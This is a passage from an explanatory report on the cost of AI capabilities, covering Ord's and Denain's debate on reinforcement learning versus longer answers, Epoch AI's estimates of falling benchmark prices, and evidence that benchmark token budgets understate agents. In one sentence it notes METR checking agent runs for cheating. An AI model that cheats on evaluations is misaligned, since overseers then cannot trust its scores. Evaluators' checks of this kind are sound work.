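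The benchmarks differ in how much costs rose. In a regression of this kind, the drop in the yearly trend equals the cost coefficient multiplied by the yearly rise in log cost. For GPQA Diamond, log cost rose by 0.62 ÷ 0.57 = 1.09 a year, or about twelvefold in cost. For AIME and SWE-bench Verified, it rose by 0.27 and 0.29, or a little less than twofold. A given increase in spending raised scores more on AIME, but costs in that sample grew slowly while scores rose very quickly for other reasons. Under a fixed budget, a model costing 10 cents could do about as well on AIME as a $1 model from three months earlier.

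Another reason may be reinforcement learning. This stage of training comes after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to right answers. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and developers have put a lot of effort into both. If it makes a model better without making its answers longer, scores can rise without more computation per answer. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that reinforcement learning mostly doesn't work this way.

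### Ord's argument about longer answers

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Sonnet 3.5. He assumed that Anthropic had trained the newer model from the older one. Sonnet 3.7's scores rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote. Ord used this line to estimate what Sonnet 3.7 would have scored with answers as long as the older model's. The gap between that score and the older model's is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers.

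| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the longer answers were about 30 times as long. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching a model to use long chains of reasoning. Two researchers at Epoch AI had earlier attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer answers, by comparing the older model with Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched off. Even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so some of the gain they credited to training came from length.

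Ord's 92% for AIME and the small effect of cost that Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found on the same benchmark seem to clash because they measure different things. Ord counts tokens for one pair of models, while the MIT group counts dollars for many models over 19 months. When the price per token falls, an answer can use more tokens without costing more. One pair of models from one company is also limited evidence for a general claim, as Ord accepts.

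A developer can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it pays for longer answers every time it generates one. If a capability needs 30 times as many tokens, each answer costs about 30 times as much to serve, however many people use it.

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord asks whether developers could avoid this by doing more reinforcement learning instead. His main evidence is a pair of graphs, published by OpenAI with o1 in 2024, that plot AIME scores against computation on a logarithmic scale covering about a hundredfold increase. A hundredfold increase in inference raises the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raises it only from about 33% to 66%, a slope roughly half as steep. At half the slope, the same gain takes twice as many factors of ten, so matching a hundredfold increase in inference would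 take a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning.

Ord found similar patterns in later models. OpenAI's training curve for o3 rises from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training. o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, as the rule predicts. GPT-5 showed a similar saving over o3, although OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning it used.

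Poor returns from reinforcement learning were tolerable while it used a tiny share of training computation. In Ord's illustration, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes total training computation from 1.01 to 1.1 times that of pretraining, a rise of only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning uses as much computation as pretraining, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that a gain similar to the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need about a million times more reinforcement learning, which nobody can afford. Longer answers would then be the main way left to turn more computation into higher scores.

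In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, February 2026), Ord said he expected appreciable slowing from 2027 rather than in 2026. He added that the problem might barely show up on benchmarks that ignore cost, since testers can keep raising the budget. That makes his forecast hard to check using scores alone.

### Denain's reply

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain agrees with Ord that the gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but doubts the 10,000-fold figure because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts whose horizontal axes had no numbers. Ord's preprint partly addresses the missing numbers by reproducing a version of the o1 chart that marks relative amounts of computation, but the small number of points remains a problem. Extending the rise from 33% to 66% as a straight line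 in percentage points implies that going from 20% to 80% takes about a 4,000-fold increase in computation, not 10,000-fold.

Better training methods could change the figure far more. Denain cites *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which compared training recipes using more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time. By Denain's reading, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If OpenAI had doubled its slope since o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning would help as much as a hundredfold increase in inference, and Ord's penalty would disappear. Nobody outside the company knows whether it has. The paper's experiments used far less computation than o1 or o3, and most used a small model.

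The same experiments also partly support Ord. Khatri and colleagues found that returns follow an S-shaped curve with a ceiling, and that many popular refinements help a model reach the ceiling sooner without raising it much. Some changes did raise it, such as more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer, which lifted it from 52% to 61% of the test problems. A slope from the steep middle of such a curve is weak evidence of what happens after another 10,000-fold increase. Public evidence is still scarce, and *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, from October 2026, notes that few such studies exist.

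Denain also points out that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. For those tasks, an exchange rate between spending on reinforcement learning and spending on inference is meaningless. Larger tasks also take more tokens, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues, so higher spending per answer may simply reflect larger tasks.

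Events in 2026 have weakened another part of Ord's case, his assumption that gains from pretraining had stalled, which fitted the evidence at the time. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, although their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica credits much of the difference to reinforcement learning, but o3 also reasons at length before answering, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better training from that of longer answers. Pretraining loss can't separate them either, because it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage, as Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

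*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures come from one company and measure how well its models predict its own code. Still, a model improved by pretraining may need fewer tokens to reach the same answer, and its users avoid the rising cost per answer unless the model is also larger or its developer charges more.

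Denain's other objection is that the high cost of long answers is temporary. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, though its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold rather than ninefold. Denain estimates that costs in general fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a $50,000 task could cost $500 after two years. Denain acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models behind part of this fall, since such models seem more brittle in other work. The saving also goes to people who can wait, because anyone who needs the best model on the day of its release still pays full price.

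## The case that expensive results soon become cheap

On the second view, the price of reaching a given score falls so fast that a record score is a good forecast of what will soon be affordable. The first system to reach a score may cost far too much for everyday work, but a year or two later other systems will reach the same score for very little. The economist Tabarrok argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) that the best new models outperform older ones and also cost less to run at any given level of performance.

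Denain used this argument against Ord in the Epoch AI newsletter. Ord had tracked the cost of running AI models on tasks from METR, a research group that measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. Every model he compared was among the best in the world when it came out, so he saw each new capability only at its most expensive. If a capability needs answers 30 times as long, it costs 30 times as much at first. If prices then fall 13-fold a year, after about 16 months the long answer costs what the short one originally did. If they fall fivefold a year, this takes about 25 months.

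### How Epoch AI priced a benchmark score

The 13-fold figure comes from a September 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI. They studied five benchmarks covering mathematics, the hard sciences and games of skill such as chess. 虎嗅网's *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means "When thinking becomes as cheap as electricity", explains why Emberson and Roodman didn't simply follow token prices. A model that charges a tenth as much per token but writes thirty times as many tokens costs three times as much to use.

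Emberson and Roodman therefore compared the cost of whole answers. For each model, they drew a curve of score against cost, which usually rises as the model gets a higher effort setting or a larger token budget. They then overlaid the curves of all available models and found the lowest cost at which any of them reached a chosen score. Repeating this for successive dates gives a price history for that score.

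With this method, an expensive new model can lower the price of an old score. In the earlier example, system A solves 60% of the tasks at $0.50 and system B solves 75% at $3.00. If B also has a low effort setting that solves 62% at $0.30, its release cuts the price of a 60% score from $0.50 to $0.30, even though B's best result costs six times as much as A's.

The main threshold on GPQA Diamond was a score of 81.25%, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). A model would get this score if it knew 75% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options, so the threshold probably corresponds to 75% after correcting for guessing.

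### The rate of decline

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the average fall at about 47% per quarter. That leaves 53% of the price after one quarter, and after four quarters

0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 × 0.53 = 0.079,

or about a thirteenth of the original price. The same calculation converts their other quarterly figures:

| | Fall per quarter | Price left after a year | Fall per year |
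|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 47% | 8% | 13 times |
| Games | 39–43% | 11–14% | 7–10 times |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 5–6% | 16–19 times |
| Score just reached for the first time | 66% | 1.3% | 75 times |
| Score reached two years earlier | 32% | 21% | 4.7 times |

Roodman and Bye say the price of a two-year-old score falls half as fast as that of a new one. This is true of the quarterly percentages, but compounding makes the yearly difference much larger. They suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for being first to offer a level of performance, until competition and better technology remove it.

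The shape of the cost curves could produce the same pattern without any premium. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 92.0% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles for $1.04 each and 92.5% for $2.33. If a successor were half a point better at every setting and cost the same to run, it would reach 92.5% for $1.04, less than half the old price. The saving would be this large because the old model reached 92.5% where its curve was nearly flat and each extra point was very expensive, and later improvements can't repeat it.

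Roodman and Bye's main example is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond. They estimate that achieving this score cost $0.30 a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna just under 18 months later, a 725-fold fall. At $1 per million tokens, $0.0004 pays for only 400 tokens, so Luna presumably answered with very little reasoning.

The model's name and the date in this example don't match. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model, on 31 January 2025, the date that Roodman and Bye give, and didn't release o3 until April. If Roodman and Bye priced o3-mini, only the name is wrong, but if they priced o3, the date is wrong and the 725-fold fall took about 15 months.

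Even over 18 months, the price in this example fell about 80-fold a year, far faster than average. At the average rate, it would have fallen only 47-fold over the whole period. One reason is that a score of 75% was still fairly new in January 2025, and prices fall fastest soon after a score is first achieved. OpenAI's o1-mini, from the previous September, had scored 60%, according to Epoch AI.

Prices can also stay flat for long periods. TechSpot reports that costs on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. The price at a fixed score can fall only when someone releases a better model or cuts a price, so a yearly average is a poor guide to price changes over the next few months.

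*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 post from the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, gives an even faster fall, calculated from the cost per task that Artificial Analysis measures on its Intelligence Index. By that measure, a given level of performance costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a slower fall, 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, but their price data ended in November 2025 and they fitted a trend through many models instead of finding the cheapest one at each date.

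Emberson and Roodman's detailed data begin in 2023, but coarser evidence suggests to them that prices fell at a similar rate from November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available. On this basis, Roodman and Bye say that the price of AI performance has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing and 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries. The battery figure compares exponential rates. Batteries took 33 years to become 100 times cheaper, while the price of achieving a given benchmark score, falling 13-fold a year, takes 1.8 years to drop that much. Roodman and Bye think their numbers are reasonably representative but warn against reading them as exact.

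### The earlier estimate from token prices

Cottier, Adamczewski and colleagues at Epoch AI had made a simpler estimate in March 2025, in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*. For each of six benchmarks, they took the score of a well-known older model and tracked the lowest price per million tokens of any model that could match it. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

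The price table that Epoch AI published with the analysis shows how the calculation works for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model cost $0.12 and scored 53%. The price of at least matching GPT-4's score had therefore fallen about 310-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year between the first and last prices. A line fitted through all the models in between gives 40-fold a year, the figure Epoch AI quoted. Most of the fall came between late February and early May 2024, when the price dropped from $6.00 to $0.13. By December it had fallen only to $0.12.

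Denain wrote in February 2026 that this estimate "isn't ideal evidence" for how fast costs fall. It ignores reasoning models and tasks where a longer answer is worth having. A reasoning model that costs half as much per token but writes 20 times as many tokens would count as a 50% price cut, although each answer costs ten times as much. Denain also thinks the estimate is unusually vulnerable to contamination, where test questions appear in a model's training data, and to developers tuning their models for well-known benchmarks. A small, cheap model that has seen the questions can match GPT-4's score without being as capable. The 2026 report fixes the first problem by pricing whole answers, but it still relies on benchmark scores, so it remains vulnerable to contamination and tuning.

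### Why prices fall

Much of the fall comes from smaller models catching up with larger ones. A smaller model needs less computation for each token because it has fewer parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Better training methods improve small models directly. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the reasoning and answers that a large model has written for many problems. The small model can then solve many of the same problems, and the developer doesn't have to repeat the work that produced the large one.

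Newer models also reach an answer in fewer tokens. Denain notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 needed about a ninth as many tokens as o4-mini for the same score. This seems to be partly because models can do more reasoning inside the computation for a single token, without writing it down. This saving may conflict with the previous one, since Denain suspects that this ability depends partly on a model's size.

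The software that serves models to customers has improved too. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than having the large model generate them one by one. With sparse attention, the model processes only some of the earlier text when it generates each new token. Other methods compress the data the model stores about that text, or pack it into memory more tightly, so that one chip can serve more users.

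The price of a given amount of chip computation has fallen by about 30% a year, according to the figure that Gundlach and colleagues used. More efficient serving also lowers costs. A November 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much agent work as before. Together, a 1.8-fold gain from serving and a 1.4-fold gain from cheaper chips would make AI about 2.5 times cheaper each year. To reach the 13-fold average, better models, shorter answers and lower profit margins would have to contribute roughly another fivefold. This division is rough because the figures measure different things, but it suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a fairly small part of the price decline.

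Finally, competition forces providers to pass these savings on. 虎嗅网 describes a cycle in which a new ability is briefly scarce, its developer charges a premium, and rivals copy it until the premium disappears, even though the old model works as well as ever. Tabarrok thinks that falling costs protect the leading companies from free open models, since their own products keep getting cheaper at any given level, but TechSpot suggests that the same trend could make it harder for them to keep prices up.

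Smaller models don't lower the cost of everything. Erol and colleagues found that new large models did the most to reduce the cost of answering questions that depend on knowledge. Denain expects that models below some size won't work well as general agents, however developers train them. If so, the cost of agent work will fall more slowly as small models approach that limit.

### How long a $3,000 result stays expensive

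If a price falls by the same factor every year, the wait for a target price is

years = log(starting price ÷ target price) ÷ log(yearly factor).

The price of a result has to fall 1,000-fold to go from $3,000 to $3. This takes about 2.7 years at 13-fold a year, and about 4.3 years at fivefold a year, the slow end of Denain's very rough range. The last column of this table allows for the slowdown that Roodman and Bye report, by assuming that the rate slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over the first two years and then stays at that rate.

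| Price of the result | At 13 times a year | At 5 times a year | Starting at 75 times and slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 11 months | 17 months | 7 months |
| $30 | 22 months | 34 months | 16 months |
| $3 | 32 months | 52 months | 32 months |

The price falls to $3 at the same time under the slowing rate and the constant 13-fold rate, but it falls to $300 and $30 several months sooner under the slowing rate. A user who would pay $30 for the result therefore waits less than the average rate implies, and a user who would pay only 30 cents waits longer.

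The o3 result on ARC-AGI, whose cost is often put at about $3,000 a puzzle, can be used to check these rates. Counting from December 2024, the price would reach $3 in the late summer of 2027 at the 13-fold rate and in spring 2029 at the fivefold rate. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the same score for 67 cents a puzzle by the summer of 2026, so the price fell much faster than either rate implied. But this was a favourable case, because o3's heavy repeated sampling left much room for savings and developers could practise on the public puzzles.

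### Savings that don't reach the user

If benchmarks overstate how useful small, distilled models are, as Denain suspects, some of the measured fall in price may not carry over to other work. How much this matters depends on whether the gap between these models' scores and their usefulness is growing. If a small model always needs five extra points on a benchmark to be as useful as an older, larger one, buyers have to wait for a model that scores that much higher, but prices still fall at the measured rate after adjusting for the gap. The measured rate would be too high if small models were becoming more specialised in benchmark questions. A good test would be to give Luna and the January 2025 model new tasks unlike any benchmark.

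Producing an answer is also only part of the cost of getting work done. A reader commenting under Roodman and Bye's article expects the combined cost of retries, checking software and human approval to fall much more slowly. Suppose an expert charges $10 to check each answer. If an answer costs $3,000, a 13-fold fall in its price cuts the total from $3,010 to about $241. Once an answer costs $3, another 13-fold fall cuts the total only from $13.00 to $10.23. The forecast of falling prices is therefore most useful for results that are very expensive now, or that a computer can check for almost nothing.

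Another commenter, Nils Lehr, asks how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering part of the cost, since AI companies have made large losses. A constant subsidy would lower every price without changing how fast prices fall, so the subsidy would have to keep growing to explain the rate. If a company broke even at the start and its costs fell fivefold a year while its prices fell 13-fold, then after three years its customers would be paying about an eighteenth of what it cost to serve them. That gap seems too large for subsidies to be the main explanation. Gundlach and colleagues also found that prices of open-weight models fell almost as fast as the rest on GPQA Diamond, and providers of those models have little reason to sell at a loss for long. Subsidies could still account for some individual price cuts.

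Lower prices may also lead users to buy more. A person can ask a chatbot only a limited number of questions in a day, but as 虎嗅网 points out, one instruction to an agent can set off hundreds of model calls. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. This is consistent with Emberson and Roodman's result, because Emberson and Roodman priced the cheapest way to reach an old score, which may not be what most customers buy.

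Falling prices are least useful to those who always need the best model. A company defending its network against attackers who use the newest models can't rely on last year's record-setting model, however cheap it has become. It may sometimes save money quickly, as when GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1, but it can't plan on that. A laboratory that wants to read every paper on a topic, an example from CatalystNeuro, needs a model that is good enough and can run thousands of times. Once a model can do that job well, the laboratory benefits from every later fall in price.

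## The case that benchmarks give AI systems too little computation

A company that would pay a person $300 for a task can afford to spend much more than $3 on an AI system's attempt. Many benchmarks stop the system at a few dollars, so their scores may be a poor guide to what it could do at a price still worth paying. Joel Becker makes this argument in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* (2026), drawing on experience at METR. One example is WeirdML, a set of 19 unusual machine-learning tasks. The benchmark's author estimates that each task would take a person a few hours, which means hundreds of dollars of labour, while the agents spend at most a few dollars per run. Becker thinks recent models would do much better with a comparable budget and might solve nearly every task.

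Becker wants AI systems to have "adequate" labour, meaning that they can spend until their scores stop rising or, for anyone who cares about cost, until they have spent more than a person would cost. The second limit is generous. Suppose a person charges $300 and always succeeds, while an agent succeeds 60% of the time. Once an attempt costs more than $180, the agent costs more than $300 per correct answer, so the person is cheaper. Paying someone to check the agent's work lowers the limit further, although $180 is still 60 times $3.

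Becker is confident partly because METR's researchers guessed wrong about RE-Bench, a set of research tasks on which agents and human experts get the same eight hours. The researchers thought the tasks were far too hard for the models of 2024 and expected scores to level off quickly as they added computation. Instead, scores kept rising when they used the computation to make more attempts and kept the best one, although scores from a single long attempt did level off.

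PaperBench, in which agents try to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, shows how unequal budgets can affect a comparison with people. Researchers with doctoral training scored about twice as high as the best agent, but they had four times as long. Becker accepts that the agents' shorter limit may have been reasonable in April 2025, when the best models stopped improving after a few hours, but expects that models a year later could have used much more time.

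### What larger budgets add

The broadest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, summarised old material when the record grew too long, and let the model submit multiple answers. The table gives the average gain over the budget that testers normally use, which for the two coding benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, is the top of the published range. The last column converts each gain to a common rate, assuming that scores rise steadily with the logarithm of the budget.

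| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

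Extra computation barely raised scores on HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria to grade answers to medical questions, but it helped a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. The small gain on TerminalBench is a little misleading because the budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems, so it amounts to fewer than one and a half problems.

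The starting budget matters as much as the final one. Published tests on TerminalBench have used between about 930,000 and 7.3 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two coding benchmarks by about 25%. A test at the low end of that range would therefore miss much more of a system's capability than the table suggests.

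On AISI's own hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released from August 2024 to February 2026, on longer attacks, one with 32 steps against a corporate network and one with 7 steps against an industrial control system. Their performance rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget, and the researchers saw no plateau.

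A fixed token limit affects long tasks most. AISI combined 78 of its hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR and found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. That number grew roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person needs, with a lot of scatter. A low limit can therefore distort a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR usually uses a 50% success rate, while AISI uses 80% here. One recent model's horizon on the hacking tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million.

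Newer models gain more from a large budget, so a low limit can also hide progress. Among models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off early as the budget grew, while the later ones generally kept improving. The newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more reliably, and less consistently by using fewer tokens. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, despite improving on average.

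*MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI built with METR, gives a sense of what AI systems can do when the spending limit is very high. An agent has to rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, passing all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Many coding benchmarks limit spending to between $1 and $10, and a $10 limit would have ended this run at 4% of what it spent. The model may have seen the original code in training, although Epoch AI also found successes on programs where it saw no sign of memorisation.

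Models failed some MirrorCode tasks despite heavy spending on computation. The longest run lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. When the benchmark came out, The Decoder reported that the best model scored 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks.

### Why the gains flatten

*Think More or Read More?* (2026) describes what happens on a single task with a simple formula:

accuracy with g tokens = p × φ(g).

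Here p is the model's accuracy with unlimited tokens, and φ(g) is the fraction of p it reaches with g tokens. One can read φ(g) as the chance that a solution fits within g tokens. Accuracy is close to zero when the budget is shorter than a solution, rises sharply around the length of a typical solution, and then levels off near p because the model can't solve the remaining problems with any number of tokens.

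A benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, so its average score can rise smoothly with the computation budget even if each task has a sharp threshold. Each increase in the budget lets the model finish some longer tasks. The curve flattens once the model has solved most of the tasks within its ability.

Agents also improve more slowly as their runs get longer. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures this in Elo points, the chess rating scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Its baseline is a system that makes independent attempts and keeps the best. If one batch has ten times as many attempts as another, it will contain the best attempt overall ten times out of eleven, so a tenfold increase in budget adds exactly 400 points. The four agent systems in the study kept improving as their budgets grew, but eventually more slowly than this baseline. Beyond that point, a user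 with a reliable way to pick the best result would do better to start several shorter runs than to extend one.

METR's own measurements show that agents' progress slows relative to people's as spending rises. Ord describes METR's chart for GPT-5, which plots cost against time horizon. The human line is nearly straight, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task, while every agent's line eventually flattens.

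The useful token budget seems to be growing. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) took the ten best models at each level of token use and compared their scores across half-year periods. Returns diminished in every period, but on most benchmarks the budget at which scores peaked grew over time. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not have the best score. These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show what a given model would have gained from a larger budget, but they suggest that a limit set in 2024 would be too low for a model from 2026.

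### Recognising the right answer

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, 50 tries give it a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 0.92.

On average, though, the user gets two or three right answers and more than 47 wrong ones. The 92% is useful only if the user can easily check the answers, for example with software tests or, in mathematics, with a proof that a computer can verify.

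Voting is a poor substitute for an automatic checker because it succeeds only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one, and after enough attempts the most common answer stops changing. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024), quoted in METR's note on metrics of model ability (2026), found that the share of problems with at least one right answer kept growing over four orders of magnitude in the number of attempts. But without an automatic checker, voting and scoring by another model stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

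McFadyen and colleagues compared models that were told whether each submission was correct with models that were told only that it had been received. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points with correctness feedback and 9.3 points without it. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where resubmitting added 16.0 points with the feedback and 12.7 without it. A programmer can often get this feedback by running tests, but someone who could provide it for an exam question would already know the answer.

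Even the scores without a verdict are slightly inflated. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong answer. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro, where models tended to keep a correct solution once they had it. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes the same failure in mathematics, where an agent submits a flawed revision even though it already has a correct proof in memory. A high score from a large budget may therefore show that the model can produce a solution, but not that a user would receive it.

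### What it costs to run the tests

Most evaluators know their limits are low but keep them low because testing agents is expensive. In April 2026, Hugging Face estimated that running one agent through PaperBench cost about $9,500, including marking. Comparing six models with three runs each would cost more than $150,000. Repeating every run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times, to measure how reliable the agents are, would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. The cheaper version of PaperBench halves the cost of the agents' work by not running the code they write, but this makes it a weaker test.

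Testers can no longer save as much computation by running fewer tasks. On benchmarks of short questions, researchers have cut computation 100-fold or more and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. On agent benchmarks, the best reduction so far is 2- to 3.5-fold, because each task is long and the results vary from run to run.

Large budgets multiply these costs. The full evaluation in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* allows 50 million tokens for each of five runs on 107 tasks, or up to 26.75 billion tokens per model. Using all of them would cost about $27,000 at an average of $1 per million. The current MirrorCode leaderboard requires 90 runs per model, each with a limit of 10 billion tokens. If every run cost as much as the gotree one, an entry would cost nearly $23,000.

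Staff time is another limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes about 1,000 runs per model, six for each task, followed by checks for cheating and for whether the model had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks, and a competitor may release a better model in that time.

Some of this expense may be avoidable. The *Decomposing* study found that 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. These runs were much less useful for predicting which new tasks a model could solve, which is what people worried about hacking most need to know. Cottier estimated in 2025 that thorough testing might cost millions of dollars a year, and argued for spending the money because an ability that is expensive today will soon be cheap enough for many people to use.

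Besides reducing cost, a low token limit can keep an easy benchmark useful for comparing models. According to an AISI post quoted in METR's note, success rates without the limit of 2.5 million tokens were too high to calculate a time horizon. But a score obtained under such a limit is a poor guide to what the models can do.

### Testing up to the cost of a person

Agents often stop before using their whole budget, so their scores may understate what they can do. PostTrainBench gives an agent ten hours on one graphics processor to improve a small language model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex models typically stopped after two to four hours, and longer runs tended to score higher. Becker concludes that the agents were probably capable of more. But an agent may also work longer because its run is going well, in which case forcing the others to continue would achieve little.

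The AISI experiment gives some reason to doubt that benchmarks give AI systems too little computation. When models weren't told whether their answers were correct, at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. These runs had plenty of tokens left, so a larger budget with the same scaffold would probably have changed little. A better scaffold might have led the models to new ideas, and McFadyen and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound for that reason. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's finding that higher effort often lowered accuracy also counts against assuming that more computation helps.

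In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026) tested AI agents with budgets comparable to human wages on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. From interviews with two frequent contributors, METR estimated that each 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500. It then started several agents from a recent record and looked for the budget at which a person and the agent would make equal progress. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR put that budget between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent progress of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

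This result partly supports Becker. For the better agents, it was worth spending hundreds of times the $1 to $10 that many coding benchmarks allow. But even $3,000 corresponds to a speed-up of only about 1.2%, and beyond that the money was better spent on a person. The estimate of human cost is rough, and experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, which METR thinks a better scaffold could reduce. The task was also unusually hard to improve on because people had long competed at it. Agents might be more cost-effective compared with people on something like WeirdML, where nobody has already found the easy improvements.

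Measuring scores across a wide range of budgets would settle the question for each benchmark. For WeirdML, a tester could run the same agents at $3, $30 and $300 a task, tell them their budget in advance, and count only the answer they finally choose. The tester would include the costs of experiments and checking, and would pay a few people to do the same tasks. If scores rise steeply between $3 and $30, the published results understate what a user could get for a tenth of the human price. If scores hardly change even at $300, the cheaper test was adequate.

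## Whether AI agents are becoming more expensive relative to human workers

A longer task costs more whoever does it, so agents can run up larger bills without becoming worse value. Suppose a software engineer charges $120 an hour, which makes a one-hour task cost $120 and an eight-hour task $960. If an agent does the same two tasks for $4 and $32, its bill has grown eightfold but stayed at about 3% of the engineer's. The useful measure is the cost ratio:

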